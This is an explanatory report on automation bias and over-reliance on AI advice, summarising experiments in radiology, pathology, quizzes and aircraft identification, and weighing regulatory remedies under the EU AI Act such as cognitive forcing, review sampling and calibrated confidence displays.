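# Sector-specific AI rules that account for over-trust and automation bias

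## What are over-trust and automation bias, and where can a rule act on them?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little scrutiny, or to miss what the system did not flag. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying people working in computerised cockpits. It now concerns regulators in many fields because much of the law on artificial intelligence (AI) depends on human oversight, which requires that a person can monitor, question, override or stop the system. Such oversight protects nobody if the person approves whatever the system produces. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), an issue brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the bias as emerging from the interaction between a human and a system. A rule written only for the software, or only for its users, will therefore miss part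 of the problem.

### The terms

Over-trust is an attitude. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes it as trust that exceeds what the system can do. A driver who believes her navigation app always knows about closed roads over-trusts it, even on days when every road is open.

Over-reliance is the behaviour of following a system's output when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this behaviour from trust, and gives the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole although he has the expertise to reject it.

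People's attitudes towards a system often match how they use it, but not always. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental studies, point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Lee and See note the reverse, where operators trust an automated controller but leave it off because they have no time to engage it. So a hospital that surveys its staff and finds them sceptical of AI has learned little about whether they catch the AI's mistakes.

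Automation bias causes much over-reliance, but it is broader because it includes failing to notice what the system left out. A writer who relies on a spell-checker instead of proofreading may accept a "correction" that changes his meaning, and may miss that he typed "form" for "from" because no red line appeared under it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that people with this bias discount information that contradicts the system, and that the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability.

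The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a system's advice even though it is better than one's own judgement. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gives the example of a commuter who shrugs off arriving late after changing route on a hunch, but may be reluctant to use his GPS again if it makes the same mistake. In the paper's experiments, people lost confidence in a statistical model after seeing it err, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster.

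Appropriate reliance lies between these errors. It means following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. A driver relies on an app appropriately if she follows it to an unfamiliar address but turns round at a barrier it does not show. This is demanding because she must tell good advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis observe that someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will get good results while merely complying with it.

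### Errors of commission and omission

The early work came from Kathleen Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes how flight computers had come to diagnose malfunctions and recommend or carry out decisions, as well as fly the aircraft. To study the effect on judgement, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had pilots of computerised aircraft fly scenarios in which they could make two kinds of mistake. Errors of commission are acting on wrong advice, and errors of omission are failing to act because the system gave no prompt. They used "automation bias" for these mistakes when they came from using automated cues as a shortcut in place of vigilant checking, but most later writers use it for the tendency behind them.

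*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flying task. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events, and the experimenters told these students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and the students who had it missed more than two of the six on average, while students without it missed hardly any. Yet the aided group did better over all 100 events, with about 89 correct responses against 84. The aided students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, so they over-relied on it without over-trusting it.

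The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is an example of an omission error outside the laboratory. Lee and See recount that its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of a commission error, Kahn and colleagues cite the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system (not an AI) led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Officials trusted the system's figures even though it was unlikely that hundreds of postmasters were thieves. One researcher on the case, quoted in their brief, blames management rather than technology, and it would be a mistake to attribute the whole affair to automation bias.

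A duty to review every output can catch errors of commission but not errors of omission, because an omission leaves no output to review. To catch omissions, a regulator has to require someone to check the cases the system passed over.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital's AI system reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. A radiologist reviews every reading and never overturns a correct one, but she accepts 80% of the wrong ones, so she catches 10 errors and 40 remain. Now suppose the hospital buys a better system that gets only 20 of 1,000 scans wrong. Because she has come to expect correct readings, she checks less closely and accepts 95% of the wrong ones. She catches 1 error and 19 remain.

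In general, if the system reads *N* scans with error rate *e*, and the reviewer accepts a share *a* of its wrong readings and overturns a share *b* of its correct ones, the errors that remain are

*N* × [*e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *b*].

The example sets *b* to zero. The table adds two variations, one in which a later fault returns the better system to 50 errors and one in which a reviewer wrongly overturns 1% of correct readings.

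| Per 1,000 scans | Older system | Better system | Better system after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings by the system | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Share of these that the reviewer accepts | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Errors she catches | 10 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Errors remaining (*b* = 0) | 40 | 19 | 47.5 |
| Errors remaining (*b* = 1%) | 49.5 | 28.8 | 57 |

Patients are better off with the new system. Even if the radiologist approved everything unread, 20 errors would remain, half as many as before. But she now goes through 1,000 scans to catch one mistake, so if the hospital told a regulator that she was its safeguard, that would mean very little. This matters most when the system gets worse, for example because the hospital replaces its scanners and the software misreads the new images. If it makes 50 errors again and her habits stay the same, 47 or 48 will get through, more than under the old system.

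The result depends heavily on the assumption about correct readings. If she overturns just 1% of them, she adds 9.5 errors and removes 10 under the older system. Under the better one she adds nearly ten and removes one, so the hospital would have fewer errors without her. A rule that simply rewarded frequent overrides could produce this result. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in their legal analysis *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that such overcorrection harms the organisation and the people its decisions affect. They also allow that a legislature might accept some extra human error to keep decisions in human hands. That choice is defensible, but a regulator should make it openly, because minimising total errors and maximising the number the reviewer catches will sometimes require different rules.

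### Five points where a rule can act

Kahn and colleagues identify the user, the technical design and the organisation as places where automation bias arises and where someone can intervene. For regulation, it helps to add the decision procedure and liability after the fact, because a regulator can change either without changing the software.

Design covers what the system shows and how. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models, the systems behind chatbots, often state fabricated content as fluently and confidently as facts, which removes a cue that might have made the reader check. A design rule could require the system to display its uncertainty, or to make rejecting an output as easy as accepting it. Bengio and colleagues cite a large experiment in which people corrected fewer AI errors when correction took extra effort, which gives the second idea some support. A design rule cannot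 account for every place where people will use the product, particularly where customisation changes its behaviour or appearance after sale.

Much depends on working conditions. A reviewer who has to clear 1,000 scans in an eight-hour day has under 29 seconds for each, and no interface will make up for that. A rule can cap the workload, set a minimum review time, or forbid employers to pay by the number of approvals. Such rules cost money for as long as they apply, and they reduce the savings that led the employer to buy the system.

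Rules about the person concern training, competence and licensing. EU law already has one for staff in general. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that organisations must take measures to support their employees' AI literacy, whereas the earlier, stricter duty was to ensure a sufficient level of it. Those who oversee high-risk systems must still have the necessary competence. Training is easy to prescribe and document, which is partly why it is popular. It is less certain that training keeps people alert. In another of Skitka's experiments, teaching people about both kinds of error reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

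A regulator can change the order and number of steps in the decision procedure. A radiologist might have to record her own reading before she sees the machine's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. A second person might read a random sample of the scans that the system marked as clear. This is the most direct way to catch errors of omission, and it gives the regulator records to inspect.

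Liability applies last, after harm has occurred, but it can also affect earlier behavior because people may act differently when they expect to answer for a result. Laux and Ruschemeier include accountability for outcomes among the factors that research has linked to automation bias. The effect depends on where the blame falls. A doctor has a reason to follow the software, right or wrong, if she risks a lawsuit only by departing from it, and a reason to overrule it if she risks one only by following it. In American road accidents, as Kahn and colleagues describe, authorities often hold the driver responsible, which can draw attention away from a design that encouraged the driver to stop watching.

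### Whom a rule binds, and how firmly

The provider or the deployer controls most of these points. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's site, defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the system. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. In the scan example, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The radiologist, as the hospital's employee, is the reviewer, and her duties come through her employer or her professional licence. A patient who puts his own scan into a chatbot at home is not a deployer, so any protection has to come from the provider.

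Providers control the design and instructions, while deployers control the workload, staffing and most of the procedure. Laux and Ruschemeier stress that automation bias appears on the deployer's side and that the provider, who has to supply the means to make people aware of it, cannot control all its causes.

A general framework applies to AI across sectors, usually with duties graded by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four risk levels, from banned practices to systems with minimal or no risk. The high-risk level includes software that scores exams, sorts job applications or assists in surgery. Because the same oversight duties must fit all of these uses, they cannot specify how long a radiologist should look at a scan. A sector rule can, because it applies to one field, such as medicine or aviation. It may be a law, a licence condition or guidance.

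These forms differ in legal force. A statute is binding, and breaking it can lead to fines or a court order. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), formally a regulation, applies directly in every member state. Guidance explains how an authority reads the law, as the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices do, with examples. Ignoring guidance does not in itself break the law, and a court may disagree with the guidance, but a prudent firm will want a good reason to depart from it. Technical standards are voluntary specifications written by standards bodies. In the EU, once the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. In practice, many companies will treat such a standard as mandatory.

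People usually expect standards to adapt faster than statutes. On that basis, Laux and Ruschemeier proposed in 2025 to use the standards to bring in research on human-AI interaction, because they thought an amendment of the AI Act unlikely in the near future. A year later, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the recitals of the Omnibus cite the late arrival of harmonised standards as one of the reasons. Regulators in medicine and aviation can also set conditions on a licence or approval, which bind the holder and can often be revised without a new statute.

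## How often do people follow wrong AI advice, and does it depend on the work?

Published rates of following wrong AI advice range from about 7% to about 80%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between a student solving puzzles and a pathologist judging tissue. The rest comes from researchers using different denominators. Some divide by only the cases where a person saw wrong advice, while others divide by every decision, including the many where the system was right.

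### Lay people answering quiz questions

The figure of roughly 80% comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, in which Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton School coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They used seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which is designed to elicit tempting wrong answers. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The tempting answer is ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

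In the first experiment, held in a laboratory, 121 people answered questions alone and 238 could consult a chatbot beside each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions and a tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short, confident explanation. Participants with access to the chatbot opened it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed correct answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident than those working alone (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

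The 79.8% figure can overstate the chatbot's influence because it covers only questions on which participants chose to open the chat. Across all questions for which the chatbot had a wrong answer, participants adopted it about 42% of the time. Some of them would have given that answer anyway, since it was also the one people tend to reach unaided. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 points, is a better estimate of the harm, and it is still large.

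*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used two-option questions on physics, probability, facts and logic that were so hard that students scored about 49%, no better than guessing. Participants discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, spending up to five minutes on each. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible and allowed it to make things up. They told participants only that "the advisor" might not always be correct.

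How often the chatbots persuaded participants depended on whether participants learned the right answer after each conversation. With that feedback, a chatbot that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21%. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants could not tell the accurate chatbot from the inaccurate one. A good record could also mislead people. In the first experiment, with 123 students, some chatbots gave correct advice four times and then argued for a wrong answer, which the students accepted in 96% of cases. There were only 24 such cases, on questions where the students felt least sure, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. These rates do not transfer directly to ordinary chatbots that are wrong by accident, because the chatbots in these experiments were instructed to persuade.

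People can also decline to answer, which in many jobs is the right response to a doubtful case because a colleague or a further test can settle it. *AI Advice Suppresses People's Willingness to Say "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes five experiments in which participants could decline. Once they had access to AI advice, they almost stopped declining, although the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, the group with AI answered more questions than the group without it but got fewer right. They must therefore have given up some correct answers of their own, as well as giving wrong answers where they would otherwise have declined.

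### Professionals on tasks from their own work

Wrong AI advice can mislead experts too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms while an AI suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was right, but in only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Radiologists also misjudge mammograms without help, so the AI may not have caused every wrong rating, but ordinary error can't explain falls of 60 and 37 points.

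More recent work in pathology points to a milder problem. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 professionals, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Laboratories need this number because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The participants judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working system, so its mistakes were real. Its estimates were highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

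Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, or about 7%, a participant who had given a right estimate alone gave a wrong one after seeing wrong AI advice. In another 29, a participant corrected a wrong estimate after seeing correct AI advice.

The 7% and 79.8% figures are not comparable. The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the participant had already been wrong alone. The rate must be higher among the cases where wrong advice could have overturned a correct judgement. The count of 38 may also be too high, because pathologists' estimates on this task vary widely and some of the changes may be ordinary variation between two readings a fortnight apart. The experiment had no group that judged the images twice without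 AI, which would have shown how much estimates vary between readings.

The same experiment measured anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to information seen early on, in this case the AI's estimate. On average, participants moved about halfway from their own first estimate to the AI's. A pathologist who had put the share at 20% and then saw the AI's estimate of 40% would settle near 30%, and the sample would cross the threshold. Moving halfway can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually improves on either. With no time limit, participants' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points without the AI to 11.7 with it. But they also moved towards poor AI estimates, though less far, which made some of their good estimates worse.

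*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that military cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than civilians did. The experiment compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They gave an answer, saw advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it in 8.3% of cases and the public in 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as skill in the practice rounds. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may explain the gap, but the experiment can't establish that because the academy selects its students, and the public took the test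 in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

The table sets the main rates beside what each one counts.

| Experiment | Who decided | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 238 laboratory participants | Wrong answers adopted, out of those seen after opening the chat | 79.8% |
| Jones and colleagues | Quiz participants without feedback | Conversations in which an always-wrong chatbot persuaded them | 48% |
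| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Wrong ratings, out of cases with a wrong suggestion | 80.2% (inexperienced), 54.5% (very experienced) |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology professionals | Right judgements that turned wrong with the AI, out of all aided estimates | 7% |
| Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | Switches to a wrong answer, out of rounds with wrong AI advice | 8.3% (cadets), 18.2% (public) |

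Professional status alone does not explain how often people followed wrong AI advice, since radiologists were near the top of the range and pathologists at the bottom. These professionals all judged study images or drawings of aircraft rather than making live decisions, and they knew that no patient or pilot depended on their answers.

### When people reject good advice

People sometimes follow wrong AI advice, but they also reject correct advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%.

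These numbers fit the formula from the hospital example. If overturning a wrong output always yields the right answer, a reviewer reduces the number of errors only when

*e* × (1 − *a*) > (1 − *e*) × *b*.

A reviewer improves on the AI only if she catches more errors than she introduces by overturning correct advice. Here the AI was wrong 25% of the time. The participants accepted about 61% of its wrong advice and overturned about 28% of its correct advice, so they caught errors in 9.7% of all cases but overturned correct advice in 20.8%, and did worse than the AI would have done alone. An inspector who saw only that they overrode 30.5% of outputs might have thought them vigilant. More detailed displays of the advice changed how often people followed it when it was right, but did not detectably help them catch errors.

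*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium), but they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23.

People working with AI did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One team in the collection ran the same design on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

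The shortfall is not a measure of over-reliance. In over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Anyone who accepted every answer from a better AI would match its score, so people score lower only when they reject good advice more often than they correct bad advice, as in the experiment with the 75%-accurate AI. These experiments are therefore evidence against a rule that simply encourages reviewers to intervene more. They are weaker evidence for fields in which the person is still better than the machine.

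The kind of work mattered too. When people chose among fixed options, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better (*g* = 0.19), although that estimate rests on 34 results and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most decisions that sector rules cover, such as diagnoses or rulings on benefit claims, are choices among options.

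Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search the newer literature and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The margins of error of the old and new shortfalls overlap, so we can't conclude that the shortfall has grown. Only 171 of the new results included a test of the AI alone, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each step of the automated process.

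People may also undervalue a tool before they use it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had seen, the chance was worth 45, 35 or 25 cents. Participants had to write the instructions themselves, which justifies some caution, but they bid 18 cents below the expected value of the most reliable tool and only 4 cents below that of the least reliable. It made no significant difference whether the failures came on easy or hard diagrams, although the researchers had expected failures on easy ones to put people off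 more. The experiment measured willingness to use a tool, not whether people would have noticed a faulty diagram.

Rejecting good advice has cost lives. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. In their own experiment, they report that cadets and civilians alike rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the analysed trials. That figure is probably too high, because the number of analysed trials is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The trials may therefore include rounds in which the person's answer was already correct, the AI agreed with it, and the person kept it.

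### What makes over-reliance stronger or weaker

Expertise helps people resist wrong AI advice, but less than the writers of a licensing rule might assume. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still rated most of those cases wrongly. Rosbach and colleagues found that reliance on the AI declined with years in the job, but only two of their 28 participants had less than five years' experience, so the finding mostly compares experienced people with very experienced ones. Shaw and Nave found that lay people who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who enjoyed effortful thinking, adopted fewer wrong answers, and that those who trusted AI adopted more.

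Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone is checking the AI's advice. Pathologists who were confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, but those who felt confident while using it relied on it more. A reviewer who says she is certain may therefore be certain only because the AI confirmed her judgment or because she accepted its answer.

How hard AI advice is to check probably explains more of the variation between kinds of work than professional status does. People who can do a task well themselves are better at noticing the AI's errors, which is how Vaccaro and colleagues explain the difference between the bird and hotel review tasks. Effort also matters, as in the experiment on correcting AI errors that Bengio and colleagues cite. For sector rules, this means that a reviewer who can compare an output with an independent record, such as a bank statement, offers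 more protection than an equally qualified reviewer who has only the output.

In two experiments, time pressure seemed to make failures worse more than it made them more common. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, participants given 30 seconds per question followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time, against 74.6% for those with no limit. But those who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer under the limit more often replaced it with another wrong one. The pathologists had ten seconds for half of their images, and the AI's advice overturned their right judgements equally often with and without the limit, 19 times in 280. With the limit, their errors in those cases were larger, averaging 28 percentage points from the truth instead of 19. But 19 cases are too few to rule out a difference in frequency, and earlier studies disagree on whether haste increases reliance.

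Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in a clinic usually comes from the number of cases, not from a time limit on a single case. A ten-second timer in an online experiment cannot reproduce conditions at the end of a long shift. Older research links automation bias mainly to people doing several tasks at once, although it also occurs in people doing only one.

**Experience of the system's errors** may explain why some studies find over-reliance and others find algorithm aversion. The people who lost confidence in Dietvorst and colleagues' model had watched it err, whereas participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues who never learned the right answers went on believing a chatbot that was always wrong. People react to the errors they see, and in many jobs they see few because the outcome arrives months later or never. Accurate systems are risky in one respect because they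 also show people few errors. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The hospital example assumed that the radiologist's vigilance would drop, which agrees with this evidence. Remedies that use feedback have had some success, as the next section describes.

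Whether advice comes from an AI or a person seems to matter less than how persuasive it is. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all of the advice, and the researchers labeled some of it as AI advice. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. The cadets switched their answers almost equally often for an AI and for a human analyst. But Jones and colleagues found that participants trusted chatbots more than human advisers, 83% against 65%. Their human advisers were other participants who had to argue in their own words, so the gap may reflect how well a chatbot argues. If so, a duty to tell reviewers that advice comes from an AI will do little by itself to make them check it.

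**Accountability** has the least evidence behind it of these factors. In the closest test, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents per correct answer, with a lottery and immediate feedback, and the share of wrong advice that they overrode rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. These participants still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and the design cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. A 20-cent bonus is also a poor substitute for the threat of a lawsuit or losing a licence.

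## Which countermeasures reduce over-reliance?

The remedies with the best experimental support make people form their own judgement or make the output easy to check. Telling people to be careful costs less but has much less evidence behind it. Several remedies also lead people to reject good outputs, so a regulator needs to know how each one affects people's decisions both when the system is right and when it is wrong.

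### Warnings and training

A general warning is probably the weakest remedy. Skitka's students and the quiz participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues all knew that their adviser could be wrong, and many relied on it anyway. Neither experiment had an unwarned group, so the warnings may have helped a little. But if a warning works by lowering trust, it will also make people doubt correct outputs. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that was right about half of them. People whose trust in chatbots was one standard deviation higher had 72% higher odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was right and 31% lower odds when it was wrong. Across all the questions, trust made no detectable difference to accuracy. A warning about a specific weakness, such as scans from a new machine, should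 do better because readers would know which outputs to doubt, though this is an untested guess.

Training takes staff time and has mixed results. In Skitka's experiment, it reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Yazan and colleagues measured participants' familiarity with chatbots and related terms, without training anyone. Those who knew more answered correctly more often when the chatbot was wrong, yet they were not detectably less likely to agree with its wrong answers. Their knowledge may have helped them find the right answer once they had doubts, without making them doubt more often. People who used chatbots more knew more about them but also trusted them more, so experience alone is unlikely to make users sceptical. These findings bear on the awareness duty in the EU AI Act, which the next section covers.

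### Explanations and easier checking

Explanations often make a bad answer more convincing, when they should expose the weak reasoning behind it. In a 2021 paper, researchers at the University of Washington and Microsoft found that explanations could make people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong, according to the Communications of the ACM article *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist quoted in the article, says explanations often create an illusion of understanding because people skim them instead of testing them.

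Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026). If software rejects an expense claim and points to a receipt that the employee submitted twice, a clerk can confirm the duplicate in seconds, although she might have needed ten minutes to find it. If software suggests a diagnosis and lists the symptoms that fit, a doctor still has to consider the other diseases that fit in order to check it, which is most of the work of making the diagnosis herself. The explanation gives her a reason to agree but does little to help her detect a wrong diagnosis.

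*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments that are consistent with this condition. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Each received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The researchers hoped that a partial explanation would make people think about the missing part. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more. Participants had the network or the sentence in front of them, which probably made the explanations easy to check.

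The same condition limits how much explanations can reduce errors of omission, because checking a report that a scan is clear means reading the whole scan.

Rules can also make AI outputs easier to correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how people in the 2,784-person experiment mentioned earlier left more AI errors uncorrected when correcting them took extra effort. Participants who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer errors. Requiring systems to make rejection as quick as approval costs little, but it doesn't help users who don't notice the error.

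A way to check answers helps only if people use it. Yazan and colleagues put a web search button beside every question and recorded which pages participants opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether participants consulted websites depended on the person and hardly at all on the question, and people who trusted chatbots more searched less. Opening more websites was not associated with higher accuracy, but consulting other AI tools was.

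This finding about web search may be too pessimistic. The researchers chose questions on which web sources conflict, and they made the chatbot's wrong answer the most common misleading one in the search results, so a quick search could easily confirm the mistake. They also had no comparison group without web access. They cite an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues on medical questions, in which web search did improve accuracy, but people with AI and web search still did worse than people without AI. A rule that only requires a system to link to its sources depends on users following the links, and in the newer experiment nearly a third never opened an ordinary web page.

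### Displayed confidence

Unlike a general warning, a confidence figure lets readers identify which outputs to doubt. It helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the outputs marked "80%" are right.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had laypeople answer science questions and doctors diagnose written cases, 30 problems each. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, made a final choice and then learned the correct answer. After each problem, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When the AI gave a wrong diagnosis that differed from the doctor's first answer, doctors accepted it 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. So a confidence figure, a first answer and immediate feedback together did not prevent over-reliance. Because every participant saw the confidence figure, the experiment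 cannot show how much it helped.

Producing the confidence figure can also be difficult. Srinivasan and Thomason later ran each question through a language model ten times and displayed the share of runs that agreed, instead of prompting the model for a confidence rating. This gave better calibrated figures but took up to ten times as much computation.

### Making people think before they accept

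*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions of cognitive forcing, in which people had to wait for the AI's answer, ask for it, or record their own answer before seeing it. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave a suggestion with an explanation and identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals.

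| Choosing the ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct, over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing cut over-reliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, participants still did much worse than people who had no AI. Across all meals, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% with forcing, so people lost nearly as much accuracy by rejecting good advice as they gained by resisting bad advice. A regulator might accept that trade in a sector where a missed AI error can kill someone, but not where rejecting good advice does as much harm as following bad advice.

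The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to think that recording one's own answer first works better than a forced wait. Its practical advantage is a dated record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's output. However, she has to do the whole task herself, which in the hospital example would use up most of the time the software was supposed to save.

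Forcing also helped some people more than others on the stricter measure, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2% to 11%, while the others went from 3% to 6%, a gain that was not statistically significant. Both groups gained about equally on choosing the ingredient alone.

Users' opinions are a poor guide to which design works. Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, found a similar mismatch with AI that drafts text. Before reviewing a draft, some of their 214 participants answered questions about the assumptions in the AI's plan, others about what would happen if a step changed, and others answered both kinds. Questions about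 assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not add mental effort, yet users thought the what-if questions more helpful. Combining the two brought no further benefit and may have done harm. A rule should therefore not assume that more questions mean more scrutiny, and a provider's satisfaction survey is weak evidence that its safeguard works.

Riva expects consumers to abandon products that demand effort, while professionals in fields such as medicine may accept it. If he is right, requiring that effort makes more sense in rules for licensed work than in rules for consumer chatbots.

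### Assistance that adapts to trust

Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to help people only when they were likely to misjudge the advice. If a participant's trust rating fell below 5, the AI added reasons for its answer. If it rose above 8, the AI added reasons why its answer might be wrong. The counter-arguments reduced over-reliance by 10–23% when trust was high, and the supporting reasons reduced how often people rejected correct advice by 13–31% when trust was low. A ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but they tested the pause only on laypeople answering science questions.

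Showing the same material every time worked less well. When supporting explanations appeared with every diagnosis, the doctors' accuracy fell. When counter-arguments appeared every time and the AI overstated its confidence, high-trust participants did worse than those who saw no counter-arguments. A rule that requires an explanation with every output could therefore do harm. Under-reliance was the larger problem for these doctors. When they initially disagreed with a correct AI diagnosis, they rejected it 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

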